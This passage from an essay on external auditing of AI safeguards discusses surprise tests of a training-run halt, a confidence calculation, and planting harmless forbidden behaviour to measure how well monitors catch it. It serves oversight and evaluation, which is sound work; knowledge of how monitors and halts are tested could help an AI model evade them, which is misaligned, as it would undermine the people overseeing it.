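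This objection applies much less to claims about safeguards. An auditor doesn't need a theory of AI motives to find out whether a training environment can reach the internet, or whether monitors cover all the jobs that a company says they cover. The 35-second halt would suit a surprise check like those in Gujarat. An auditor could pick jobs at random, order them to stop without warning the teams that run them, and time the result. If 59 such tests in a row succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident that the halt fails less than one time in twenty:

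0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

A second kind of test could involve planting harmless examples of forbidden behaviour to see how many the monitors catch and how long people take to respond. An audit made up of such tests would give fairly good evidence that the safeguards work as the company says, but much less evidence that they are enough for the next model.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that their proposal could become a checkbox exercise if the standards are poor or fall behind the technology. They want auditors to choose their own measures rather than merely confirm the ones a company has picked. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true, because a change to a model or its software could make a sound conclusion misleading within days. OpenAI's September guidelines contain a similar rule for its safety cases. If somebody discovers a problem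 that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its procedure for pausing every affected training run.
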